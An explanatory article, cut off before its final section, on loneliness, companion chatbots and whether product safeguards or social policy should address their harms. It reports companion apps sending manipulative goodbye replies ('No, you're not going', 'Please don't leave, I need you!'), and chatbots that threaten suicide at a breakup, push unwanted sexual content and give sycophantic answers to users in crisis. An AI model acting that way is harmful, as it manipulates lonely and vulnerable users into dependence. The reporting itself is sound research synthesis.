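# Loneliness and chatbot harms: safeguards in the product or interventions in society

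## Loneliness, companion chatbots and the harms at issue

Chatbots are computer programs that hold a conversation in ordinary language. Current chatbots run on large language models, which learn from vast amounts of text to produce plausible replies. Most people use them for information, schoolwork or office tasks, but many also turn to them for company, friendship, romance or emotional support. Using any chatbot for these latter purposes is companion use.

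Some users of companion chatbots are lonely, and some of those come to depend on the chatbot, see less of other people or get a dangerous answer when they are most distressed. Proposed responses are either product safeguards or social interventions. Product safeguards are changes that a developer makes to the model, the app around it or the rules on who may use it. Social interventions are community, clinical or public-policy measures to reduce loneliness or isolation itself, such as befriending schemes, talking therapy and social prescribing, in which a health worker refers a patient to community activities and support. Which should take priority depends largely on what one thinks is causing the harms.

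### What loneliness is and how researchers measure it

Loneliness is the distress of having fewer or poorer relationships than one wants. Social isolation is having few contacts or ties, whether or not one minds. The World Health Organization (WHO) makes the same distinction in *Social connection linked to improved health and reduced risk of early death* (2025), which summarises the findings of its Commission on Social Connection. Either condition can exist without the other. *Loneliness, social isolation, and living alone* (Nakou, Dragioti and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an older person who lives alone and has an active social life, and of another who shares a home and still feels profoundly lonely.

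Researchers cannot observe loneliness from outside, so they have to ask people about it. The best-known instrument is the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA) Loneliness Scale. In the full version, people rate 20 items about their relationships from 1 to 4, for a total between 20 and 80. Large surveys tend to use a three-item version, in which people report how often they feel that they lack companionship, how often they feel left out, and how often they feel isolated from others. Each answer usually scores 1 to 3 points, for a total between 3 and 9. None of the three questions uses the word "lonely", which helps with people who would be embarrassed to apply it to themselves.

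Other surveys ask how often a person feels lonely. A single question is easy to ask and understand, but the headline figure depends on the cut-off, since "at least some of the time" includes far more people than "often". The time frame also matters. If researchers ask how lonely someone feels right now, before and after a chat, they may detect relief that has gone by the end of the month. Because studies use different scales, reviewers often convert results into standard deviations (SDs), a measure of how widely scores spread. If the SD is 10 points, a fall of 3 points is an effect of 0.3 SD.

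Researchers measure isolation by counting contacts instead. Chen, Yang and Chang (2026) used both kinds of measure in *Companionship-oriented conversational AI use and loneliness among community-dwelling older adults*, a study of 427 people aged 60 or over in Guangzhou, China. They measured loneliness with the three-item UCLA scale and human ties with the six-item Lubben Social Network Scale, which covers contact with relatives and friends, the chance to discuss private matters with them and the help they could give.

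Whether a chatbot looks helpful can depend on what researchers measure. If a man feels heard by a companion app and so stops ringing his brother, his loneliness score may improve while his network score gets worse. In a study that measured only loneliness, he would count as a success.

### How common loneliness is, and its links with illness and death

WHO estimates that about one person in six worldwide is lonely. Down To Earth's *Loneliness global health crisis, 1 in 6 affected in last decade* says the figure covers 2014 to 2023, mostly before the current chatbots. Between 17% and 21% of people aged 13 to 29 reported feeling lonely, with the highest rates among teenagers. The rate was about 24% in low-income countries and about 11% in high-income ones. Data on isolation are thinner, but WHO estimates that it affects up to one in three older adults and one in four adolescents. The causes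 WHO lists include poor health, low income, living alone, weak community infrastructure and digital technology.

The case for treating loneliness and isolation as a public-health matter rests largely on studies of mortality. The most cited is *Loneliness and social isolation as risk factors for mortality* (Holt-Lunstad and colleagues, 2015), a meta-analysis, which pools the results of earlier studies. After controlling for other possible explanations, it found that the odds of dying during follow-up were 26% higher for lonely people, 29% higher for isolated people and 32% higher for people living alone. It found no reliable difference between feeling alone and being alone in how strongly each was linked with death.

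These are associations. Researchers cannot randomly assign people to be lonely, and illness could explain part of the link. Someone with a failing heart goes out less and also dies sooner, even if loneliness plays no part. *Public health nurses for case finding, assessment and referral*, a paper on finding isolated older adults, argues for a causal reading. The meta-analysis by Holt-Lunstad and colleagues used only studies that followed people forward in time, for an average of seven years across 3.4 million participants, and excluded people with severe or terminal disease. This weakens the objection but does not eliminate it, because participants' health at the start still affected the results of the meta-analysis.

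Later work supports the earlier figure for isolation better than the one for loneliness. *Social isolation as a risk factor for all-cause mortality*, another meta-analysis, found a 33% higher risk of death among isolated people. Nakou and colleagues, who pooled 52 studies of older adults, found only a 14% higher risk among the lonely, and a statistical test pointed to publication bias, the tendency of journals to publish positive results rather than null ones. They also calculated that a new study's result would probably fall between an 11% lower risk and a 46% higher one. Age may explain part of the gap between the two loneliness figures, since Holt-Lunstad and colleagues found stronger links in samples with an average age under 65.

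WHO links loneliness to about 871,000 deaths a year, as well as to stroke, heart disease, diabetes and cognitive decline, and reports that lonely people are twice as likely to become depressed. Turning an association into a death count requires assuming that it is causal, so the 871,000 is best read as an estimate of the deaths loneliness causes if that assumption holds.

### Who uses chatbots for company

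A companion app, such as Replika or Character.AI, is built for companionship. The chatbot has a name and a personality, and the user comes back to the same friend, partner or fictional character. A general-purpose assistant, such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, is built for many tasks, but users also find company in it. The attractions of the two overlap. *AI as a Therapist, Companion, and Romantic Partner* (Grohol, 2026) lists constant availability, a non-judgemental manner, continuity over time and the absence of the social costs that make people hold back with one another.

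Most use of AI for companionship seems to happen outside the companion apps that have been the focus of public worry. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues surveyed a census-matched sample of 2,028 UK adults before enrolling them in a trial (*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, 2025). A third said they had turned to AI for company, social contact or emotional support in the previous year; 8% did so weekly and 4% daily. Among those users, 68% had gone to general-purpose assistants and only 5% to products designed for companionship, so a law that covered only companion apps would miss most of the behaviour. In the United States, 27% of adults who use the internet report significant emotional or social use of AI, according to Elon University's *Imagining the Digital Future Center reports on ‘The Rise of AI Companions’* (2026).

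The figures for young people vary widely, mostly because researchers have asked them different questions. When Pew Research Center asked US teenagers in autumn 2025 whether they had used chatbots for emotional support or advice, 12% said yes. In a RAND Corporation study reported by The Washington Times (2026), 19.2% of people aged 12 to 21 said they had sought help from chatbots when sad, angry, nervous or stressed, up from 13.1% a year before. Common Sense Media's *AI Use by Tweens and Teens* (2026), a survey of 1,204 American children aged 9 to 17, found that 37% of those who use AI had discussed feelings or personal problems with it. Results can also differ widely with the wording of questions in a single survey. The Jed Foundation's *JED Releases Preliminary Research on How Teens Are Using Artificial Intelligence* covers more than 5,500 students in schools that take part in the charity's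 programmes. Nearly three in five had used AI when they felt sad, stressed or lonely, but only a little over one in ten talked to it for companionship.

The newest and broadest survey, described in *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions* (Gault, 2026), covered more than 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries. The polling company Gallup and the Digital Wellness Lab at Boston Children's Hospital published it in November 2026. One in three respondents had used AI as a companion. About 93% had at least one strong in-person friendship, so most of the companion users must have had one too, though people with a good friend can still be lonely.

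The number of users in trouble is much harder to estimate. The closest figure to a direct count is OpenAI's estimate, in *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), that 0.15% of ChatGPT's users in a given week show signs of potentially heightened emotional attachment to it. The same share had conversations with explicit indicators of possible suicidal planning or intent, and 0.07% showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. These categories overlap. Although 0.15% is a tiny share, it amounts to 1,500 people in every million weekly users, which is a large number of people for a product of ChatGPT's size.

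OpenAI warned that small differences in method can change such numbers a lot. Screening for a rare disease poses the same difficulty. If a detector wrongly flagged one ordinary user in a thousand, it would produce about 1,000 false alarms per million users, not far below the estimate of 1,500. It would also miss people whose messages show no signs of a problem. A company can see how someone writes to its chatbot, but usually not whether that person has stopped seeing friends.

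### Three harms

The most acute harm occurs when someone who is suicidal or psychotic writes to a chatbot and the reply endorses a delusion, supplies dangerous information or misses the danger. Deaths of young users have led to lawsuits. Grohol partly blames sycophancy, the tendency of language models to agree with the user, which is strongest when the user sounds certain or emotionally invested. A general-purpose chatbot also cannot do what a therapist does between sessions, such as checking that a patient has followed a safety plan or calling the emergency services. Even people who are not lonely can get a harmful reply, and it can happen on the first evening they use a chatbot.

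Emotional reliance takes longer to develop. It means depending on a chatbot for support at the expense of relationships, wellbeing or obligations. Signs include distress when the service is down and trouble ending a conversation. Frequent use is weaker evidence of emotional reliance than it seems. Common Sense Media found that 42% of children who use AI daily would find it hard to go without it for a month, but children use AI mostly for fun and homework, and many of them may be worried about doing their schoolwork without it.

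Chen and colleagues show why use and reliance need separate measures. In their Guangzhou sample, companion users scored about 1.2 points lower on loneliness than non-users with average human ties, after adjustment for health, household and other circumstances. The gap was wider among people with weak ties (1.6 points) and narrower among those with strong ones (0.7). Yet among the 168 users, each extra point of emotional dependence was associated with 0.75 points more loneliness. So the same data can make companion use look good or bad, depending on whether one compares users with non-users or dependent users with casual ones. The sample was not random, and the study surveyed people only once, so it cannot show what caused what.

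The remaining harm is loss of human contact. Substitution, which some researchers call displacement, means that time or closeness with a chatbot replaces time or closeness with people. Chatbot use is a complement when it leaves human contact intact or increases it. A widow who talks to an assistant while everyone she knows is asleep loses no human contact, but if she starts skipping her weekly card game to talk to it, that is substitution. Grohol, drawing on a review of social internet use, similarly says that digital contact can help people reconnect with others or give those who find company threatening a way to retreat. Someone who retreats may feel content for a while, so a loneliness scale alone can miss this harm.

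### The suspected loop

Together, these pieces suggest a loop in which a lonely person tries a chatbot and finds it patient, attentive and always available. They use it heavily and perhaps come to rely on it. They spend time with it that they might have spent with other people, or friends begin to seem slow and demanding by comparison. Their relationships weaken, they become lonelier, and the chatbot becomes more attractive. Loneliness has some tendency to perpetuate itself even without technology, since lonely people are quicker to notice social threats and expect less from an encounter. A companion that never rejects them lets them comfortably avoid testing those expectations.

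Survey data fit the loop, but they fit simpler explanations equally well. In the Common Sense Media survey, 54% of children who use AI daily felt lonely at least some of the time, compared with 33% of those who use it less than once a month or never. Its researchers suggest both that lonely children seek support from AI and that overuse displaces healthier ways of coping. Gallup's researchers also found more loneliness among young people who use AI as a friend, and they also could not say which came first. Anne Maheux, a developmental psychologist at the University of North Carolina, thinks both may be true, as a loop would require. In OPB's *Nearly 2 out of 3 teens and tweens use AI chatbots* (2026), she points to preliminary evidence that young people with worse mental health seek out AI and that using it may then worsen their problems. The pattern may not hold for everyone, since the older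 adults in Guangzhou who used companions were less lonely than non-users. Trials can test the individual links, and Kirk and colleagues have run one that varied how strongly a chatbot encouraged users to bond with it.

Product safeguards would break the loop where companion use becomes heavy and where heavy use displaces contact with other people. A developer can reduce relationship-seeking, which is behaviour that invites a bond, such as claiming to have feelings, disclosing personal details or showing personal interest in the user. It can also prompt breaks, have the model encourage users to see friends, or keep children out. Keeping children out depends on enforcement. The most popular chatbots officially require users to be at least 13, but nearly half of American 9- to 12-year-olds have used a chatbot or companion, according to the Youth AI Safety Institute's *Almost half of tweens have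 used an AI chatbot or companion* (2026).

Social interventions can reduce the number of people who turn to chatbots out of loneliness, and can give lonely people alternatives, such as a group to join or a therapist to see. They can also rebuild relationships that have already weakened. But they cannot easily change how a chatbot behaves towards someone who already uses it for hours a day.

A chatbot's bad answer in a crisis is not part of the loop, because it can hurt someone who was never lonely and hardly used the chatbot. Only a change to the product can alter the answer, but clinical care can make it less likely that a person in crisis has nobody else to ask.

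## The case for repairing or withdrawing the product

Many researchers and campaigners hold chatbot companies responsible for these harms. They accept that loneliness explains why some people open a companion app. But if the app then pleads with them to stay, affirms a delusion or answers a suicidal message badly, they blame choices that the developer could have made differently.

Some people who share this view would repair the product while people go on using it. Others would withdraw it, at least from children, until the company shows that it is safe.

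### Harms as results of design

Raedler, Swaroop and Pan (2025), in *AI Companions Are Not the Solution to Loneliness*, call the harms of companions a "technological problem" and argue that many of them are foreseeable and preventable consequences of design. Iyer (2025), in *New Research Sheds Light on AI 'Companions'*, describes the four design choices they have in mind. These include anthropomorphism, or giving the chatbot human qualities such as a custom voice or a face, and sycophancy, which developers train into the model to build trust. Developers also borrow from social penetration theory, which holds that people grow close by revealing personal things to each other. The chatbot encourages users to confide in it and shares personal details from an invented past in return.

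Raedler and colleagues trace emotional dependence to design choices that make the chatbot seem more like someone who knows and accepts the user. They trace addictive use to gamification, meaning features borrowed from video games, such as rewards for daily chats and small in-app payments. Users also come to rely on the chatbot's personality staying the same, so an update that changes it can distress them.

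Such features are easy to find. In *Playing Games with My Heart*, Rauh, Blankvoort and colleagues (2026) followed a script to check five popular companion apps for dark patterns, before and after paying for a subscription. Dark patterns are interfaces that steer or mislead users for the designer's benefit and at the users' expense, whether or not anyone intended it. The researchers recorded 87 cases of misleading, hidden or delayed information, along with other kinds of dark pattern. On HiWaifu, a full-screen video advert plays whenever the user opens a chat, and closing the chat brings up a prompt to try similar characters. Linky has daily tasks and slot-machine games. Replika's character keeps a diary, which suggests that it goes on living while the app is closed. Because the researchers examined only the apps' screens, they can show that these features exist but not how much they harm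 users.

For *Breaking Up is Hard to Do*, Chen and Hiniker (2026) interviewed 16 people who had been in a romantic relationship with a companion chatbot when they were between 18 and 25. Most also shared parts of their chats. The companions coaxed users to keep talking, claimed to need their care and sometimes pushed sexual content on people who did not want it. When one user suggested breaking up, the chatbot threatened suicide. Chen and Hiniker recruited participants through online forums and by contacting people who had posted about their companions, so the study cannot show how common such behaviour is.

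### The commercial incentive

The usual explanation for why companies build products like this is that they earn more when people stay longer. Longer use gives a company that sells advertising more chances to show adverts, and subscribers who would miss the companion are less likely to cancel. Muldoon and Parke (2025) argue in *Cruel companionship* that designing for maximum engagement can exploit some users' loneliness.

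Bernstein (2026), in *From Bans to Recalls*, a policy brief for the Brookings Institution, adds that competition keeps even well-meaning companies from acting alone, because a company that makes its chatbot less habit-forming loses users to rivals that do not. Bernstein believes this is already happening with general-purpose assistants, and attributes a change in how ChatGPT handles suicidal thoughts to competition for users.

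The strength of the incentive depends on how the company makes money. Under a flat monthly fee, someone who talks all night pays the same as someone who talks for ten minutes but costs the company more in computing. The company has a reason to encourage attachment, because it wants customers to renew, but less reason to encourage long sessions. Advertising rewards both, and Bernstein reports that companies are increasingly turning to it.

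Training can push in the same direction without anyone planning it. Developers commonly show people alternative replies, ask which they prefer, and train the model to produce more replies like those. People tend to choose replies that are warm and agree with them, but nobody asks them three months later whether the advice was good or whether they still see their friends. Bernstein cites a 2026 article in *Science* by Cheng and colleagues, who found that sycophantic AI promotes dependence.

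### What companion apps do when users say goodbye

The best evidence that companion apps work against their users' wishes comes from how the apps respond when people try to leave. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) tested six apps, with 200 conversations on each. A language model played the user and, after four exchanges, sent an ordinary goodbye, such as "I think I'll log off now". Two people then judged whether the app's reply was manipulative.

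"Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions" examined how six companion apps replied when users said goodbye. On five of the apps, 37.4% of the replies were emotionally manipulative. The rate was 59% on PolyBuzz, 57% on Talkie, 31% on Replika, 26.5% on Character.AI and 13.5% on Chai. The sixth app, Flourish, which focuses on mental health, produced no manipulative replies in 200 conversations.

The researchers then tested whether such replies keep people chatting. They paid 1,161 adults to talk for 15 minutes with a companion chatbot the researchers had built. When participants said goodbye, the chatbot sent either a neutral farewell or one of five manipulative replies, and participants could then leave or continue for up to ten minutes. In a separate experiment, 1,137 people read the same manipulative replies, or a neutral one, and rated how likely they would be to stop using an app that replied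 that way.

| Reply to the goodbye | Share of manipulative replies in the audit | Average messages sent afterwards | Intention to quit the app (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral farewell | – | 0.23 | 45.6 |
| Fear of missing out ("before you go, I want to say one more thing") | 15.5% | 3.60 | 43.0 |
| Restraint ("No, you're not going") | 13.4% | 1.59 | 73.8 |
| Pressure to respond ("I didn't even get an answer!") | 19.8% | 1.46 | 60.2 |
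| Premature exit ("You're leaving already?") | 34.2% | 0.98 | 47.9 |
| Emotional neglect ("Please don't leave, I need you!") | 21.1% | 0.93 | 70.0 |

All five manipulative replies kept people talking longer. Replies that hinted at something left unsaid did so by making people curious, and anger explained some of the extra messages after all five. Enjoyment did not explain the increase. In three-quarters of the 250 continued conversations that the researchers read, the participant said again that they wanted to leave, and many stayed polite. In a further experiment, the appeal to curiosity worked as well after a five-minute chat as after a 15-minute one, so it does not depend on an established bond.

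The headline result, that manipulation increased engagement up to 14-fold, is less alarming than it sounds. People who got a neutral farewell hardly ever wrote again, so even 3.6 messages is a large multiple. The most effective reply kept people for 98 seconds on average, compared with 16 seconds after a neutral farewell. The participants were paid and had no history with the chatbot, and nobody followed them to see whether they came to harm. It is unknown how a lonely person would respond to such pleas every night for a year.

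The study is stronger evidence against the idea that the market will solve the problem. Customers seem ready to punish crude manipulation, since people were much more likely to say they would quit the app when the chatbot pleaded with them or tried to restrain them. But the appeal to curiosity kept people longest and did not make them any more inclined to quit. In a summary of the research for a public talk, however, De Freitas (2026) says that people become less curious when they sense the manipulation.

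Nobody outside the companies knows whether developers wrote instructions that produce these replies or the model picked them up in training. De Freitas told the Harvard Gazette, in *Got emotional wellness app* (2025), that companies might not know about the specific messages. That weakens the claim that they intended the harm, but not the claim that they could have foreseen it. A small team found the pattern with 200 short conversations per app, a test any of these companies could have run before release.

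### Repairing the product

Flourish suggests that a companion can do without manipulative farewells, and supporters of repair think companions can do without many other harmful features too. De Freitas, whose earlier work found that companions made people feel less lonely, said in *When Users Say 'Goodbye' to AI* (Karpas, 2026) that chatbots could in theory keep the benefits without the negatives.

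Raedler and colleagues propose that the app state in the conversation, not only in its terms of service, that it is no substitute for human contact. They also propose time limits like those in some gambling rules, screening people for vulnerability before giving them access, and penalties for companies that advertise mental-health benefits without clinical evidence. *Harmful Traits of AI Companions* (2025) focuses on the chatbot's character and recommends companions that are secure instead of needy, support the user's human relationships and allow for a healthy ending.

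*Reducing the Potential Harms of AI Companions*, published by Issues, collects responses to an essay on teenagers and chatbots. One response, co-written by the Harvard legal scholar Jonathan Zittrain, proposes redesigning chatbots so that minors choose a role at the start of a conversation and the chatbot keeps to it throughout. At present, a chatbot can help a teenager with calculus and then drift into being a friend or a therapist without anyone deciding that it should. Under the proposal, a chatbot in the tutor role would correct mistakes and leave some of the work difficult, and children below a certain age could not choose a companion.

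Some of these repairs look more promising than others. Michal Luria of the Center for Democracy and Technology told Karpas that very few users mistake a chatbot for a person, and that knowing what it is does not stop them from responding to it socially. If so, a notice that the companion cannot replace human contact may change little, because people mostly know this already. Removing the plea at the end of a chat depends less on the user's resolve.

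### Withdrawing the product until it is shown to be safe

Bernstein thinks most repairs leave too much of the problem unsolved. She divides the harm into three layers. The first is missing guardrails, the protections that should stop a chatbot from encouraging suicide or sexually exploiting a child. The second is addictive design, including sycophancy and anthropomorphism. The third is disrupted social development in children and eroded social skills in adults. She thinks most legislation deals only with the first layer.

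Her third layer most clearly separates her position from ordinary product safety. Adolescents learn to get on with people partly through disagreement, embarrassment and conflict, and a companion that is always available and reassuring spares them all of these. Even if a chatbot handled every crisis correctly and never begged anyone to stay, a 14-year-old could still spend evenings with it when she would otherwise have learned how to make up with a friend after a quarrel.

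Bernstein therefore wants the burden of proof to fall on companies, as it does on drug makers. Before launching a new companion, a company would have to show that the product operates within guardrails, does not foster excessive use and does not displace human relationships. She proposes recalls for companions already on the market. A regulator could order a company to withdraw an unsafe product until it had fixed the fault, though she expects most companies would act before being ordered to, as carmakers generally do. Many fixes could reach users as software updates. She would also require companies to report adverse effects and changes in use, such as the hours people spend with a companion, since many already collect such data.

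On this reading, bills that would bar minors from companion chatbots are recalls rather than bans, because a redesigned product could return. Bernstein points out that the US Food and Drug Administration first responds to over a third of drug applications with a letter listing deficiencies, and that most companies that resubmit eventually win approval.

The American Institute for Boys and Men, or AIBM (2025), wants companies to "prove then scale" instead of "ship and see". In Issues, the founder of the Center for AI and Digital Policy calls for a ban on emotionally immersive companions for minors, because these products make money from dependency. Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy group, calls the design of companions inherently deceptive. If that is right, no repair can remove the deception, because the product exists to simulate a relationship.

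### Whether a better product would be enough

Calling a harm preventable means claiming that a different design would have avoided it. The claim is most convincing when a chatbot answers someone in crisis, because the reply itself can do the damage and the developer controls the reply.

The case for repairing or withdrawing the product is less convincing for emotional reliance. Part of a companion's appeal is that it is patient and available at any hour, and it would still be both if every dark pattern were removed. People also seek company from general-purpose assistants, which attract them without gambling-like rewards or an animated partner. Users' circumstances also matter. Liu, Pataranutaporn and Maes surveyed 404 regular companion users for *The Heterogeneous Effects of AI Companionship* and found that use did not directly predict loneliness, but that personality and the size of people's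 social networks mattered. Better design is an even weaker remedy for missing human contact, because switching to a better-behaved chatbot does not give a friendless person any friends.

Defenders of product safeguards can reply that a manufacturer has to remove a hazard even if doing so leaves the customer's original problem untouched. Common Sense Media's contribution to Issues compares safeguards to seat belts, which did not stop the car industry from succeeding. Seat belts were also worth installing even though they did not make anyone a better driver. A design change also applies to every user at once, including people whom befriending schemes will never reach.

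This reply works as a defence of safeguards, but it means abandoning the larger claim that the harms are simply a technological problem. Some of the harms occur only when a person with few alternatives uses a badly designed product, so changing either the product or the person's circumstances could prevent them.

### How far the comparison with drugs and cars holds

Drug regulators weigh benefits as well as risks, which is why they approve cancer treatments with severe side effects. Bernstein's three requirements for a new companion concern only harm. A closer analogy would also count the relief that some users report. Bernstein herself cites a study of students who used Replika, in which 3% said that it had halted their suicidal thoughts. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) notes that 90% of users in one such study were lonely, against 53% of comparable students,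 and suggests that companions may be a lifeline for students in acute distress. These are self-reports, but a regulator following the drug analogy would have to consider them.

Doctors can also try to give a drug only to the patients it will help, but the people companion chatbots help may be the same people they harm. AIBM's *Synthetic companions, real risks* calls this a "vulnerability paradox", because the young people who might benefit most also seem the most exposed to harm. This also complicates efforts to repair the product. If companies screened out vulnerable users, as Raedler and colleagues propose, they might turn away those with the most to gain.

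The comparison with cars has a different weakness. A car still serves its purpose after its brakes are repaired. But Bernstein counts anthropomorphism among the features a recall could remove, and a companion app can hardly provide companionship without it. A general-purpose assistant could stop simulating friendship and still help with homework, but such a recall would in practice ban an app that sells only simulated friendship.

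Proving that a companion does not disrupt social development would also be hard. Brookings' *Why AI companions need public health regulation, not tech oversight* (2025), an earlier statement of the same argument, says that approval takes about nine years for a drug and seven for a medical device. Proof for a companion could take just as long, and by then the model would be obsolete. Because these products keep changing, Bernstein wants regulators to monitor them for as long as they remain in use.

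Bernstein has a stronger answer to the concern that withdrawal would do harm, because her proposal is narrower than the word "recall" suggests. Her brief does not cover assistants for therapy or elderly care. The measures she endorses as recalls apply only to children, and for adults she has in mind chatbots that lack guardrails, encourage suicide or induce psychosis. She also argues against waiting, because more people become attached every month and later changes will hurt them more. In Issues, Zittrain objects that blocking access also does harm, since teenagers lose the good uses of chatbots and companies put their effort into keeping children out instead of making better products. Bernstein expects the opposite from companies, because one that wants its young customers back would have to build something safer.

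She calls her evidence that companions make loneliness worse "early". It may be enough to delay a product for children, who cannot judge the risk for themselves and cannot repeat their adolescence, but it is a weak reason to take a companion away from an adult who says it helps.

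## The case for treating isolation itself

People who treat loneliness as a public health problem start from the fact that a lonely adult who loses a companion chatbot is still lonely. They see heavy companion use as partly a symptom of isolation, because people turn to chatbots when they lack friends, services and places to meet. Most also want product safeguards, but they expect little from them unless someone deals with the isolation too.

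### Companion use as a symptom

Suppose a man moves to a new city for work, knows nobody there and talks to a companion app every evening. The developer removes the app's manipulative farewell messages and adds a prompt to take breaks. The app is now better, but he still spends his evenings alone. He may use it as much as before or, if he enjoys it less after the changes, look for a more accommodating one.

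Brookings' *What happens when AI chatbots replace real human connection* gives this reason for using chatbots for relationships: "Because we're lonely." The share of US adults with ten or more close friends has fallen from 33% in 1990 to 13%, and the share with none rose from 3% to 12% by 2021. ChatGPT came out at the end of 2022, so it cannot have caused that rise. The timing suggests that the need came before the chatbots, but it doesn't show that the people who lost friends are the ones now talking to them.

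Some children themselves link their chatbot use to isolation. In Internet Matters' *Me Myself AI Report* (2025), 16% of vulnerable children said they used chatbots because they wanted a friend. Among all children who used chatbots, 12% said they did so because they had no one else to speak with. That is a lot of children, but most child users did not give this reason. Some were bored or wanted to discuss a subject they liked.

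Mental health care is also in short supply. RCPsych's *Half a million children on mental health waiting lists in England* (2026), a statement from the psychiatrists' professional body, counts 550,610 children and young people waiting for treatment at the end of November 2025. More than half had waited over a year and 30% over two years. The college fears that the delay could fuel a dangerous reliance on chatbots. The Bennett School of Public Policy (2025) cites an analysis of health-service data in which 16,522 people had waited more than 18 months for mental health treatment, compared with 2,059 for planned physical care. In *One in four teens turn to AI chatbots for mental health support*, Jon Yates, who runs the Youth Endowment Fund, says of teenagers who cannot get support: "They need a human not a bot." However, the waiting-list figures do not show how many of the people waiting use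 a chatbot instead.

Even a well-behaved chatbot may not give lonely people what they lack. In an experiment covered by The Star's *Lonely?* (2026), two weeks of daily messages with a chatbot reduced loneliness by about 2%, no more than writing one sentence a day in a journal. The study's lead author, Ruo-Ning Li, suspects this is because the relationship isn't reciprocal: users receive support but never give any. Some companion apps imitate reciprocity by claiming to need the user's care, but critics want developers to remove this sort of behaviour.

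Safeguards could plausibly drive users to a less careful product, since companion apps differ widely in how often they manipulate people who say goodbye. But the risk depends on the safeguard. Time limits or a cooler manner might drive a lonely user elsewhere, whereas hardly anyone would switch apps because of better replies to suicidal messages. Rules that bind every company would also leave fewer careless products to move to, although anyone with a powerful enough computer can run a freely downloadable model that no company supervises.

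### What Shelmerdine and Nour ask of clinicians

Susan Shelmerdine and Matthew Nour make the medical case in "AI chatbots and the loneliness crisis", an opinion feature in the Christmas 2025 issue of the medical journal *The BMJ*. According to a summary from the journal's publisher, BMJ Group, they report that nearly half of UK adults feel lonely at least occasionally and almost one in ten often or always, so they find it unsurprising that many people look for company elsewhere. They worry most about the young, who may be learning to form emotional bonds with chatbots that have no capacity for human-like empathy or care. In one study they cite, a third of teenagers used AI companions for social interaction, and one in ten found the conversations more satisfying than those with people.

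Shelmerdine and Nour propose that clinicians treat problematic chatbot use as a new environmental risk factor when assessing someone whose mental state is disturbed. The clinician would first ask gently about chatbots, particularly around holidays, when vulnerable people are most at risk. If the answer was concerning, the clinician would ask more directly about compulsive use, dependency and emotional attachment. Shelmerdine and Nour also want research into how common the harms are, treatments for dependency, and regulation that puts long-term wellbeing ahead of engagement. But they call evidence-based strategies for reducing isolation and loneliness "paramount".

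Shelmerdine and Nour call chatbot use a risk factor, so they see it as contributing to illness, not only as a symptom. Their screening questions would be useful even if it were only a symptom, because a patient who admits to talking to a chatbot every night may be describing a compulsion, a lack of anyone else to talk to, or both. But screening reaches only people who see a clinician, and it helps them only if the clinician has something to offer. In England, a child whose answers caused alarm could join a queue of more than half a million.

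### Social connection as public policy

*From loneliness to social connection* (2025), the plain-language summary from the WHO Commission on Social Connection, attributes loneliness partly to causes that people can't fix alone. Poverty leaves people with less time and fewer places to meet others. Discrimination, disability, unemployment and unwelcoming neighbourhoods can also isolate people. The Commission therefore wants governments to strengthen "social infrastructure", such as parks, libraries, cafés and public transport, where people often meet by chance. On this view, a council can affect loneliness without realising it, for example by cancelling the last bus home from choir practice.

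Chido Mpemba, the Commission's co-chair, wants social connection integrated into all policies, including those on education and employment. WHO member states gave the idea some backing in May 2025, when they adopted the World Health Assembly's first resolution on social connection, which urges governments to develop evidence-based policies and programmes. Eight countries, including Japan, Denmark and the United Kingdom, have adopted national policies. Al Majalla's *Loneliness and isolation* describes smaller efforts, including peer support for older people on low incomes in South Africa, and storytelling and gardening on social prescription in Korea.

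The Commission also sees a role for technology. It lists robot companions alongside befriending schemes as ways to provide regular interaction, and includes chatbots among the tools that might reach people who cannot leave home. It calls for research into which tools help and which harm, and admits that few countries have studied how well their national policies work. Its report makes a good case for treating isolation as a public responsibility, but offers much weaker evidence that governments already know how to reduce it.

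### Why the isolated may be more exposed

Zhang Qiyang, Zhang Renwen and Liu Nan add an argument about inequality in "How AI companions could deepen social inequality", published in *Nature Human Behaviour* in September 2026. SmarterArticles' *The Loneliness Divide* (2026), which quotes Nanyang Technological University's statement on the paper, describes a "rich-get-richer" pattern. People with strong family ties and friendships tend to use companions as a complement, for instance to rehearse a difficult conversation. People who are isolated or cannot get mental health support are more likely to use them as a substitute. This substitution may lead to social deskilling, in which people lose interpersonal skills because they get less practice with one another. Nanyang Technological University (2026), where Zhang Renwen works, describes a similar process, in which relying on an agreeable chatbot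 makes real company feel more demanding and less rewarding.

The three researchers borrow a model from safety science, in which harm occurs when weaknesses in several layers of protection line up. A teenager might have no close friends, be waiting for therapy and use an app that no regulator has checked. Fixing any one of these weaknesses could prevent the harm. They consider governance the most urgent gap, because many countries regulate companion chatbots as ordinary consumer apps. They recommend age-appropriate design, limits on manipulative features and compulsory crisis procedures, along with support for human connection. Their argument therefore supports treating isolation, but does not rank it above product safeguards.

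The paper is a framework built on existing studies, and its central claim has some support. For *The Rise of AI Companions* (2025), Yutong Zhang and colleagues surveyed 1,131 American adults who used Character.AI and analysed more than 460,000 messages that some of them had donated. They found that the link between companion use and wellbeing depended on how people used the chatbot and on their social lives offline. Users with smaller social networks were more likely to say that companionship was their main reason for using the app. Those with limited networks who sought emotional support had lower wellbeing, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Companions May Worsen Loneliness for Vulnerable Users, Stanford Study Finds* (2026). Zhang compares such companionship to a "social snack" (Stanford University, 2026), which relieves loneliness for a while but lacks what people need in the long run. These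 findings are associations, and people may confide in a chatbot more when their lives are already going badly.

The older companion users in Guangzhou, however, were less lonely than non-users, and the difference was larger among those with weak human ties. If the rich always got richer, the difference should have been largest among people with strong ties. The two studies differ in age group, country and product, so both patterns could be real, but the rich-get-richer pattern can't be assumed to hold everywhere.

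Research on the early internet gives similar reason for caution. According to SmarterArticles, Robert Kraut, who also worked on the Character.AI study, found in 1998 that new internet users became slightly lonelier. When his team followed up the same households, most of the negative effects had gone. In a second sample, however, internet use predicted better outcomes for extraverts and people with more social support, and worse outcomes for introverts and people with less. An average can therefore hide harm to a minority, and an early finding can fade within a few years. The comparison with chatbots is imperfect because internet users in the 1990s could meet other people in chat rooms.

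If isolated people bear more of the risk, safeguards that suit the average user may fail them. For this reason, *Emotional Support with Conversational AI* (2026) argues for targeted protections instead of a single design for everyone, and for sharing responsibility among designers, platforms, policymakers and communities.

### Loneliness as a private purchase

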